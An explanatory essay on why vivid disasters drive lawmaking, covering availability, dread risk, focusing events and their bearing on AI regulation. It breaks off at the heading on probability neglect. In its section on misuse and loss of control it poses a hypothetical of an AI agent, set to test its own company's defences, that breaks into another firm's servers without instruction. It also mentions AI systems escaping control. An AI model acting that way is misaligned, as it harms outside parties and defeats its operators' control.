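# Why vivid disasters drive lawmaking: availability, dread and probability neglect, and what they predict for AI

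## How a disaster can lead to a law: the steps and the terms

Legislatures often pass new laws soon after a disaster, but not reliably after the disasters that kill the most people. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of gun deaths in the United States between 1989 and 2014. Yet Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019) that a single mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15% over the following year. The other gun deaths, about 30,000 a year, are mostly suicides and ordinary homicides that get little public attention.

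Psychologists have studied why some risks frighten people more than the statistics justify, and political scientists have studied how that fear leads to a bill. Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence because the AI harms easiest to picture, such as faked videos of real people, are different in kind from the one some researchers fear most, which is people losing control of AI systems.

### Expected harm

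Anyone who says that lawmakers focus on the wrong disaster needs a measure of which disaster matters more. The usual measure is expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do.

In an invented example, Risk A kills 100 people every year, while Risk B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. A's expected toll is 100 deaths a year. B's is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or 1,000 deaths a year, which is ten times as many.

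A lawmaker who judged by experience would rank them the other way round. The probability that B doesn't occur in a given year is 0.999, so the probability that it doesn't occur during a thirty-year career is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. Over that career A kills 3,000 people and B most probably kills none. Measures against B can still be the better choice. Halving A saves 50 lives a year, while cutting B's probability by a tenth saves an expected 100 a year.

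The weak point of the calculation is B's probability. Anyone can count A's deaths, but nobody can work out B's probability from the record, and the ranking depends on it. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, B's expected toll falls to 100 a year, the same as A's. A century without a catastrophe would do little to show which estimate is right, since it is about 90% likely on the higher one and 99% likely on the lower one. Expected harm also counts only totals. Someone who cares whether the victims accepted the risk, or whether a country could recover from losing a million people at once, may rank the risks differently without being mistaken.

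### From the event to the statute

People who were not at a disaster learn about it mostly from reports, which include the place, the number of dead, and footage and faces. Birkland (2019) notes in a conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, that journalists reliably give prominence to events with vivid imagery and sympathetic victims. The footage doesn't show how often such disasters happen, or the years without one.

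People use these reports to judge how likely the harm is and how much to fear it. Psychologists have described several ways these judgements can differ from the expected harm. People may judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). They fear some kinds of death more than the toll alone would suggest, typically deaths that seem catastrophic and beyond anyone's control (dread risk). They may also react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is (probability neglect).

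Public demand combines many such private judgements into something a politician can respond to, such as letters, poll numbers or a campaign for a remedy. Organised groups also shape this demand, so it is more than the sum of people's fears. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, Birkland (1998) found that such events can mobilise interest groups, and that groups often try either to widen the issue or to contain it.

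A bill turns the demand and a proposed remedy into legal text, with definitions, duties, penalties and sometimes money. The statute is whatever text gets through the committees, the votes and the signature. Most bills don't get that far. Luca and colleagues counted 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 laws in the American states between 1990 and 2014.

In *Behavioral Public Choice*, the economists Viscusi and Gayer (2015) argue that human misjudgement enters this chain through voters, who press for policies that match their fears, and again through officials, who have the same psychology as everyone else. If the median voter misreads a risk, majority rule will tend to carry the misreading into policy. An official also has less reason to correct a mistake than a private person has, because a bad rule mainly harms the people who live under it. Viscusi and Gayer report, but doubt, the view that training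 and employment dispose officials to reason more slowly and carefully. If that view is right, a legislature might discount some of the public's alarm. We can't tell from theory alone whether the later steps increase the error or reduce it.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He used it loosely, to cover a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and even a policymaker's personal experience. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of rising medical costs.

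Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term "focusing event" so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines it, following Birkland, as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a particular area or community, or reveals possible future harm to one, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. A near miss can therefore qualify if it reveals a danger. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will draw. In his own work, he looked for effects over the two years after an event.

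The definition excludes some very large disasters. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 fell outside it, although the pandemic had killed more than two million people by the time they wrote and dominated Congress's agenda. It unfolded over months, experts had expected something like it, and it had no single location. Such problems usually reach lawmakers through indicators, meaning statistics that worsen until somebody acts, although Birkland and his co-authors concede that fast-rising indicators can work much like a sudden shock.

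A law needs more than attention. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for lawmakers' attention. The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists and advocates have ready. The politics stream consists of the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is the short period when the three come together and a law can pass. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the streams' independence to the "garbage can" model, an older theory of how organisations decide, in which problems and solutions exist separately and combine unpredictably.

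The remedy therefore often has to exist before the disaster. Attention tends to shift to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, and most policy windows close with no major change. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings dominate the agenda just as much but, according to DeLeo and colleagues, do not often change policy, because opposing camps use them to promote rival accounts of the problem.

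Kingdon's scheme also suggests why risk B would fare so badly. A problem gets noticed through an indicator, feedback on an existing programme, or a focusing event. Risk A has an indicator, because it produces a statistic every year. Risk B produces no statistic and, during most careers, no event. If no programme deals with it, there is no feedback either. People who want action on it have only arguments and symbols until it happens.

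### Misuse and loss of control

With AI, it matters whether a person directed the harm. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a student makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate or a fraudster clones a voice. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside the direction of the people responsible for them, and that those people cannot readily stop or correct them. This can cause harm that nobody intended.

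Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside people's direction and they can't stop it, and a case can meet only one of these conditions. Suppose a company sets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to test the company's own defences, and the agent breaks into another firm's servers, which nobody told it to do. If the engineers notice within the hour and switch it off, this is at most a partial case, because they kept the power to stop it. If a criminal had ordered the same break-in, it would be misuse, although the victim would have suffered the same damage. Many harms from AI are neither misuse nor loss of control. For example, when a chatbot gives a sick person bad medical advice, the user meant no harm and the maker can still withdraw the chatbot.

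The difference matters for lawmaking because misuse usually involves a victim, a culprit and an existing offence that a legislator can extend by a few lines. Most misuse is also frequent and limited in scale, closer to risk A than to risk B, although using AI to help make a dangerous pathogen would be misuse on the scale of B. The most serious loss of control also resembles B, because it could kill millions of people or more and specialists disagree widely about its probability. Smaller failures of control may well produce focusing events, but it is harder to know how much evidence they provide about the chance of a large one.

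### What would make a law an overreaction

Whether a law is an overreaction depends on its costs and benefits, though critics often use the label because the event behind the law was small. Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes costs without producing offsetting benefits. An underreaction is a policy whose net benefit (benefits minus costs) is smaller than an alternative would have delivered. Maor's *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014) defines underreaction more simply, as a response to increased risk that is systematically slow, insufficient or missing.

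The cost-benefit definitions of overreaction and underreaction are not symmetrical, and taken literally they can mislabel a law. Suppose a law costs 8 units and prevents 10 units of harm, when a milder law would have cost 3 and prevented 9. The strong law has a net benefit of 2 and the mild one a net benefit of 6. Most people would say that the strong law goes too far. Yet under these definitions it is not an overreaction, because its benefits exceed its costs, and it even counts as an underreaction, because the alternative would have done better. It makes more sense to compare the added cost of a stricter law with the added harm it prevents. The strong law overreacts because it costs 5 units more than the mild one and prevents only 1 more unit of harm. A law underreacts when a further measure would have prevented more harm than it cost.

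On either version, the benefits include all the harm that the law prevents, whatever event prompted it. If a statute passed after a mass shooting cut all American gun deaths by 1%, it would save about 300 people a year. A statute that only made mass shootings rarer could save fewer than 100 people a year, and that benefit alone would have to justify its cost. Luca and colleagues point out that the burst of bills they found after mass shootings need not mean that politicians are overreacting, because on deadlocked issues a salient event may allow changes that people had long wanted.

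A disaster can also be evidence of how likely such disasters are. Suppose lawmakers think it 90% likely that a certain catastrophe has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and 10% likely that the chance is 1 in 100. Their overall estimate is 0.19% a year. If the catastrophe then happens within the year, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, raises the probability of the higher figure from 10% to about 53%, and the overall estimate triples to 0.57%. In this example, lawmakers would be right to triple their concern after a single event. They would be wrong to do so after one more death from a cause that already kills thousands every year, because the count was already known and has barely changed.

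In hindsight, a well-designed law against risk B will look like wasted money in most decades, because the harm it guards against didn't occur. A fair comparison therefore uses the costs and probabilities that lawmakers could reasonably have estimated when they voted. People can dispute those estimates. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, also by Maor, treats overreaction as both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation, since people disagree about what counts as a cost or a benefit.

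A disproportionate law doesn't prove that anyone misjudged the risk, because governments sometimes overreact on purpose. Maor argues that in the financial crisis of 2008, central banks lent enough to try to overwhelm the panic, and Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the banks, which it cut to $475 billion once the system had steadied. He calls this a deliberate overreaction that worked. That is hard to square with his own definition of overreaction, because a policy that stops a panic has produced a benefit. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019), Maor holds that elected executives may also overreact to pander to voters and claim credit. They may underreact to avoid blame, which can lead to a deliberate overreaction later.

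## Availability: ease of recall and judged frequency

Frequency is hard to judge, so most people estimate how often dams fail by how easily they can recall a failure, instead of looking up the record. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973).

People don't need to recall cases to judge how easily they would come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the guesses correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually listed.

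The shortcut usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But an event is also easier to recall if it was recent, dramatic or on the news every night. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident is more likely. They suggest that a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war has a similar effect, although a film is not evidence of how likely such a malfunction is. When an event seems to have no precedent, people try to imagine a story that leads to it. If they can't think of a reasonable one, they treat the event as very unlikely or impossible.

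### Letters and famous names

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. All five letters are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of them. For each letter, the median estimate was that it came first twice as often as third. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

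The test letters were exceptions, however. In the word count the researchers used, only eight consonants were more common in third place than in first, so a person who guessed "first" for every consonant would be right more often than wrong. The experiment demonstrates a bias, but it doesn't show how often the bias misleads people about ordinary questions.

The experiment with famous names doesn't have this problem. People heard a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A difference of one name is hard to notice, but without a bias about half of the 99 should have answered correctly.

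In a later experiment on pairs of personality traits, Tversky and Kahneman described people's frequency judgements as generally accurate, with a slight but systematic bias. Neither of the two earlier experiments suggests that people are very bad at judging frequency.

### The feeling of ease and the number of examples

People found the famous names easier to recall, but they also recalled about 50% more of them than of the other names. They may have judged frequency by how easily the names came to mind or by how many they recalled. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) designed experiments in which these two cues would lead to opposite answers.

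In one experiment, researchers asked 40 women at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. Most people can think of six easily but struggle to reach twelve. Women who described six assertive acts rated their assertiveness at 6.3 out of 10, while those who described twelve rated theirs at 5.2, even though they had recalled more examples. Among women who described unassertive acts, those who gave twelve examples rated themselves more assertive than those who gave six. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but a second experiment with 158 students found a statistically significant pattern in the same direction.

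In a third experiment, the researchers played music that participants could blame for their difficulty in recalling examples. According to Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), participants then relied on the number of examples and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve than after recalling six. Fewer experiments of this kind have tested frequency estimates themselves. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes one with only 28 undergraduates, who gave the lowest estimates when they believed that something irrelevant had made recall easier.

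Later researchers disagree about whether the ease-of-retrieval effect is real. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 582 effect sizes from 142 papers and found a medium-sized effect. Publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results, could account for up to a third of it. In the standard experiments, the feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect, so other factors must also contribute.

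Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post that was not peer reviewed, reanalyzed the same data. Seven tiny samples had heavily influenced the original estimate, and giving larger samples more weight reduced the effect to about zero. The post also reports two failed replications of the assertiveness experiment, one with 1,323 American adults in Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues' *Moderation of Classic Social Psychological Effects by Demographics* (2019), and a preregistered one in Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer's *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*.

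A failed replication with a sample of 1,323 is hard to explain away, and the assertiveness result now looks doubtful. That matters little for lawmaking, because the dispute is about whether the feeling of ease affects judgment separately from the examples people recall. A legislator who can remember three bridge collapses and no deaths from heat will tend to misjudge the two risks either way.

### Judged causes of death

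In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues compared people's estimates of deaths with mortality statistics. Sunstein describes the method in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work. The researchers told people that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. In a separate task, people picked which of two causes killed more.

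People overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism, homicide and cancer, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma, emphysema and diabetes. They believed accidents killed more people than disease, and homicide more than suicide, when the opposite was true in both cases. The mistake about homicide and suicide matters for gun law because so many American gun deaths are suicides.

Slovic attributed these errors to availability. The overestimated causes are dramatic and heavily publicized, while the underestimated ones kill one person at a time and are common in non-fatal form. But people also hear about deaths among their relatives, friends and colleagues. Someone who thought only of that circle would probably recall a death from stroke but none from a tornado, and would rank those two causes correctly. They would have no examples to help them compare tornadoes with botulism.

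Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested these explanations against each other. Recall from a person's own circle predicted the choices better than press coverage did. A rival account did about equally well. On that account, people have a roughly correct sense of the frequencies but pull their estimates towards the middle, so rare causes come out too high and common ones too low. (Cancer doesn't fit, since it is common and people overestimated it anyway. Fear may raise some estimates independently of recall.)

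These results weaken the claim that the news explains most everyday errors about risk. They are less relevant to disasters such as dam failures. Hardly anyone has a friend who died in one, so most people get all their examples from the news.

### Learning the odds from experience

People exaggerate some rare dangers and ignore others, as the American Economic Association (2016) notes in a summary of research on flood insurance. This is partly because of how they learn the odds. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), some participants read the odds of a gamble, while others learned them by pressing buttons that produced sample outcomes. Those who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight, and those who sampled gave them too little. The samplers drew only a few outcomes, so many rarely or never saw the rare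 one, and they gave extra weight to whatever they had seen last.

A working life is also a small sample, and most thirty-year careers pass without a disaster like risk B, which has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Suppose 1,000 lawmakers, each in a different country, estimate that chance from what they have seen over their careers. About 970 have seen no such disaster and put the chance at zero. Nearly all of the other 30 have seen one and put it at 1 in 30 a year, 33 times too high. The estimates average out to about the true chance, although each one is far from it.

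A real legislature can't rely on that average, because its members have lived through the same years in the same country. They will tend to make the same errors at the same times, underrating the disaster until it happens and overrating it afterwards.

### Flood insurance after a flood

Purchases of flood insurance in the United States are one measure of how long the reaction lasts. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy separate cover through a federal programme. They can consult detailed maps of the risk. The government sets the premiums and barely changes them after a flood, so price is unlikely to explain a jump in purchases.

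Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases in American communities before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007, allowing for fixed differences between communities and for yearly changes in each state. He found no trend before a flood. Policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and were 9% above the pre-flood level a year later. The increase then faded, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, purchases rose and fell in the same way. The size of the effect did not depend on how much the flood cost.

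Purchases also rose in communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with one that was, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. Residents did not respond more strongly when the flooded area included the county whose flood history was most like their own. Local stations in markets with a major flood carried more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Coverage seems to have led people to buy whether or not the flood was good evidence of their own risk.

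Gallagher then asked whether sensible learning from the full record could produce this pattern. Ignoring any initial belief, the full-record estimate is the number of flood years divided by the number of years observed. With 5 floods in 50 years, it is 10%. Another flood the next year raises it to 6/51, or 11.8%, and ten dry years after that lower it to 6/61, or 9.8%. This kind of learning predicts a small jump and a slow decline, but actual purchases rose more and fell back faster.

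The model fits better if older years count for less. In a hypothetical case, a flood comes every tenth year, so the true frequency is always 10%, and each year counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it. Dividing the total weight of the flood years by the total weight of all years gives an estimated frequency of 3% just before a flood, 22% just after it and 7% five years later.

Forgetting is one possible explanation for the discounting. Another is that new residents may not know about floods that happened before they arrived, and Gallagher shows that a model built on this assumption can also reproduce the pattern. The increase faded faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with high and low migration showed no statistically clear difference. Insurance records also don't measure beliefs. Owners get renewal notices, so some may have kept paying after they stopped thinking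 about floods. If so, public attention faded sooner than purchases did.

### When one event is good evidence

A flood adds little to what residents already know from decades of records and a published map, but people can learn a great deal from other events. Gallagher contrasts his flood results with a 2004 study by Davis of reactions to news of a cancer cluster, in which learning from the full record did fit the data. In a summary of his work, Gallagher (2014) points out that all the cancer cases occurred within three years, whereas the floods were spread over decades. A run of cases in a place with no such history is a good reason to revise an estimate sharply. Those cases would also be easy to recall, so we can't tell from the speed of a public reaction whether people have made a mistake.

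Even the reaction to floods may have left people better off. Economists generally think too few American homeowners have flood insurance. If so, homeowners err mainly by going without it when there has been no recent flood, and a flood temporarily corrects this. Gallagher suggests that longer contracts or automatic renewal could preserve the increase in coverage, though he cautions that most owners pay 30–40% more than their expected losses and that some may buy too much insurance after a flood. Sunstein adds that the recent past is often the best guide available to people with little information.

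Ease of recall is a poor guide to disasters larger than any that have already happened. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to limit the size of loss that flood plain managers thought worth worrying about. A community that builds a wall after a flood may therefore build it only as high as that flood reached.

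## Dread risk: why some deaths frighten more than others

People can know which of two hazards kills more and still be more afraid of the other. In the 1970s, a group of psychologists in Oregon studied which features of a hazard, apart from its death toll, make it frightening.

### Nine scales and two factors

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether the risk of each activity or technology was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity or technology would have to be.

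Participants also rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. Five scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, how soon death follows, how well scientists understand it, and how well the people exposed to it understand it. The other four covered how far skill or care protects a person, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or many at once, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the hazard calmly or feel gut-level dread.

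Averaging the answers gives nine numbers for each hazard, and many of them rise and fall together. Hazards that seem new, for example, also tend to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that finds such groupings and replaces them with a few underlying dimensions. In 1978, two dimensions captured 80% of the variation in the average ratings. Researchers now usually call them "dread" and "unknown". A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as catastrophic, often fatal and beyond their control. It scores high on unknown if it seems new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. (Lack of control belonged mainly to the unknown factor in 1978, but the same researchers later found that it went with dread.)

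Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. These participants put the hazards in much the same order of risk as the Oregonians had (a rank correlation of 0.83), and two similar factors captured 84% of the variation. Their average ratings for five of the hazards were:

| Hazard | Dread (7 = most) | Kills many at once (7 = most) | Personal control (7 = most) | Perceived risk (safest = 10) |
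|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 34 |
| Handguns | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 77 |
| Smoking | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 56 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 50 |

Participants dreaded flying more than smoking but rated smoking as the greater risk, so they were not judging by dread alone. Across all 30 hazards, the dread and unknown factors together accounted for 60% of the differences in perceived risk. Hazards seemed riskier when they scored higher on dread but less risky when they scored higher on unknown, although one might expect a new technology to seem riskier for being unknown.

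### Demand for regulation

In a 1978 study, researchers told participants that an unacceptably high risk called for serious action, such as legislation. The riskier a hazard seemed, the more participants wanted its risk reduced (correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the study's two groups). Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* reported that dread was the factor most closely tied to how much the public wanted strict regulation. Experts' ratings of risk had little to do with dread or with the other factor, how unknown a risk seemed, and mostly followed expected yearly deaths.

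Fox-Glassman and Weber did not find the link between how risky people think something is and how much they want that risk reduced. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, yet on average considered their current risk about acceptable. They wanted motor vehicles to be 5 to 8 times safer. These averages are shaky because participants judged the present risk acceptable in about two-thirds of all answers, so a few extreme answers could move the result. By the same averages, participants apparently wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. There is better evidence that dread raises perceived risk than that it raises demand for a law.

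### Signal value

Some accidents cause far more alarm than their damage would explain. In his review, Slovic attributed this to signal value, the degree to which people take an accident as a sign of worse to come. A train crash can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it hardened opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter rules for the whole industry. Slovic found that signal value was highest for hazards that scored high on both the dread and unknown factors.

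In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) made this part of a broader theory of why events that experts consider minor can have large social and economic effects. They argued that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the public's response to a hazard.

Treating an accident as a signal can be sensible. A single failure in a new type of reactor may reveal a fault in every plant of the same design. Similarly, residents learn more from a sudden cancer cluster than from another flood. But it would be a mistake to treat every failure in an unfamiliar system as equally informative.

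### Road deaths after September 11

People can rate a risk as dreadful without changing what they do, so ratings on a seven-point scale can't show whether dread affects behavior. The best-known evidence that it does comes from American road deaths after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) uses "dread risk" more narrowly than Slovic does, to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once. He proposed that Americans avoided flying after the attacks, that some drove instead, and that road deaths rose as a result.

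Driving was more dangerous than flying. Gigerenzer notes that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. That trip is about 3,000 miles by road, so flying would have had to become roughly 250 times more dangerous before driving it was safer.

Air passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Nobody recorded who drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked for signs in the traffic statistics. Before the attacks, Americans were driving about 0.9% more each month than a year earlier. In the last three months of 2001, the increase was 2.8% overall and 5.2% on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. A year after the attacks, the extra driving had largely disappeared.

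He then compared each month's fatal crashes with a baseline, the average for that month in 1996–2000 plus nine, because the early months of 2001 had run slightly above the averages. From October 2001 to September 2002, fatal crashes exceeded this baseline by 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people who Gigerenzer says died as passengers on the four hijacked flights.

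The timing does not fit perfectly. The extra driving on rural interstates was greatest in the last three months of 2001, when there were about 106 extra fatal crashes a month. Over the next nine months, the extra driving on those roads decreased, but extra fatal crashes rose to an average of 132 a month. If most of the victims had been driving to avoid a flight, one would expect the crashes to fall too.

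### How much of the rise fear explains

Other researchers reached very different totals for the same three months of 2001. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reported Gigerenzer's first estimate of 353 extra deaths. Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, estimated 1,018 by projecting the trend from earlier in the year. But most of their extra deaths were on local roads, and a disproportionate share were pedestrians and cyclists. Few of those people can have died because somebody drove across the country instead of flying.

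Three Cornell professors, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, counted deaths in private cars separately from those in commercial vehicles, because truck drivers were not choosing between driving and flying. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that only the non-commercial deaths had risen, which he took to rule out bad weather or road conditions as the cause. In their published work, they estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and attributed only about 185 of them to additional driving. The rest would need another explanation, such as worse driving.

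Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, found no significant national increase in mileage or traffic deaths. In the Northeast, however, they found more deaths and more fatal accidents in which a driver received an alcohol- or drug-related citation. They suggested that people near the attacks were under stress and drove badly. Their mileage test used only nine monthly figures, too few to rule out even a fairly large national rise in driving.

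*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a published comment on Gigerenzer's first study, raises a more basic problem. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National totals can show less flying and more driving, but not whether the same people switched or why. New security checks also made flying slower and less convenient, which could have put people off even if they weren't afraid.

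Some people probably died because they drove to avoid flying, but 1,595 is better read as an estimate of all the extra road deaths. Stress may have caused many of the other deaths. Those deaths would still be harm from the public's reaction to the attacks, but they would not show that people had chosen the more dangerous way to travel.

The pattern was weaker in Spain after bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people on March 11, 2004. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, a smaller and shorter reaction than the American one, but they didn't drive more. Highway traffic and fatal highway accidents both fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spaniards reacted differently because they had less of a car culture and better public transport, and because decades of terrorism had made an attack less shocking. People's response to fear depends partly on the alternatives they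 have. In the United States, driving rose most in states with many miles of major highway per resident, and this mattered more than closeness to New York.

### What the averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric method explains far less of individual risk perception than its averages suggest. Averaging people's ratings removes most of the disagreement between them before the analysis begins. For example, if differences in dread between hazards accounted for 20% of the variation in individual ratings, and the other 80% were personal and random, averaging 100 people's ratings of each hazard would cut the random part from 80 to 0.8. Dread would then account for 20/(20 + 0.8), or about 96%, of the variation in the averages, even though the individual ratings were the same.

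Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averages hide variation and can make people look more consistent than they are. Agreement among their participants about risk was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 in the more uniform Oregon group. Averages are suitable for explaining why people in general fear nuclear power more than food colouring, which is what the method was designed to do. They are less useful for predicting who will write to a legislator, since those people may be far from average.

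Later studies support the two factors, with some changes. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that catastrophic potential, fatality and gut fear consistently formed one factor, and that being unknown to the public and to scientists formed another. But for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. That matters for AI because much of the worry about it concerns control, and people could feel they have no control over AI without expecting it to kill anyone.

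### Where AI falls

The psychometric tradition treats AI as a new hazard over which people feel little control. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), a study of a national sample of American adults, starts from that description. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduces the Basel Risk Norms, for which people rated 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the usual nine scales. But a single rating for "artificial intelligence" covers risks as different as a fake photograph and human extinction, and other recent surveys measure concern rather than dread.

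AI may already be moving down the unknown scale as people use it. In *Between AI fear and digital agency*, an online survey experiment with 1,800 participants, people who used social media or were comfortable with technology saw less risk in generative AI, and unfamiliarity increased fear that it could blur what is real. But *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), based on a survey of 960 Americans, concludes that people can use these systems competently without knowing about potentially harmful ways in which companies develop them.

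Different AI harms would probably score differently on the nine scales, though the placements here are inferences, not survey results. Sexual deepfakes are new, and victims have no control over them. But they harm people one at a time and seldom kill, so they should score fairly low on dread. The original scales also fit deepfakes poorly, because they concern death rather than humiliation. People can be furious about deepfakes and want them banned without dreading them in this sense.

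An attack in which someone used AI to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid would score much higher, because it could kill many people who had never accepted the risk and could do little to protect themselves. It would also seem fairly familiar, since people already know about terrorism and epidemics. A severe loss of control should score high on both factors, roughly as nuclear power did in 1978, because it could be catastrophic and specialists disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen.

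People rank their concerns differently when asked about them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, warnings of catastrophe raised concern, but participants still worried more about job losses, bias and disinformation than about catastrophe. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, stresses that the warnings did not make people less alert to present problems, so legislators need not fear that discussing catastrophe will distract the public from them.

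Experts are also divided. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. Ease of recall may have affected the experts too, or they may have cared about things the severity ratings left out.

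### Dread without an event

A dread score measures how people feel about a hazard when a researcher asks, and they may not think about it again for months. Commercial aviation was already one of the most dreaded hazards in the 1978 study, yet Americans kept flying in large numbers until September 2001. The attacks turned a general unease into a reason not to take a particular flight. Some people drove instead, but the extra driving had mostly ended within a year.

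Loss of control has the same problem in a stronger form. Most people have never seen a plane crash but can easily picture one, whereas they would have to imagine how an AI system might escape control. If Tversky and Kahneman were right, people who can't imagine it will tend to dismiss the risk. The 2013 ratings are consistent with this, since the hazards that seemed riskiest were both dreaded and well understood. If the pattern holds for AI, uncertainty about how loss of control would happen could make it seem less risky, even to people who find the idea terrifying.

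People also need a practical way to act on their fear. Americans afraid of flying could drive, while many Spaniards apparently had no convenient substitute for the train. A legislator worried about deepfakes can extend an existing offence, but one worried about loss of control of AI has to choose between remedies that specialists still dispute. An incident would make loss of control easier to picture, but it wouldn't settle that dispute. The incident wouldn't have to be a large disaster, since Three Mile Island had its effect through its signal value, as a warning of future accidents. Polls taken after the AI agent breaches of 2026 can help show whether people saw those incidents as warnings too.

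## Probability neglect: fear that ignores the odds

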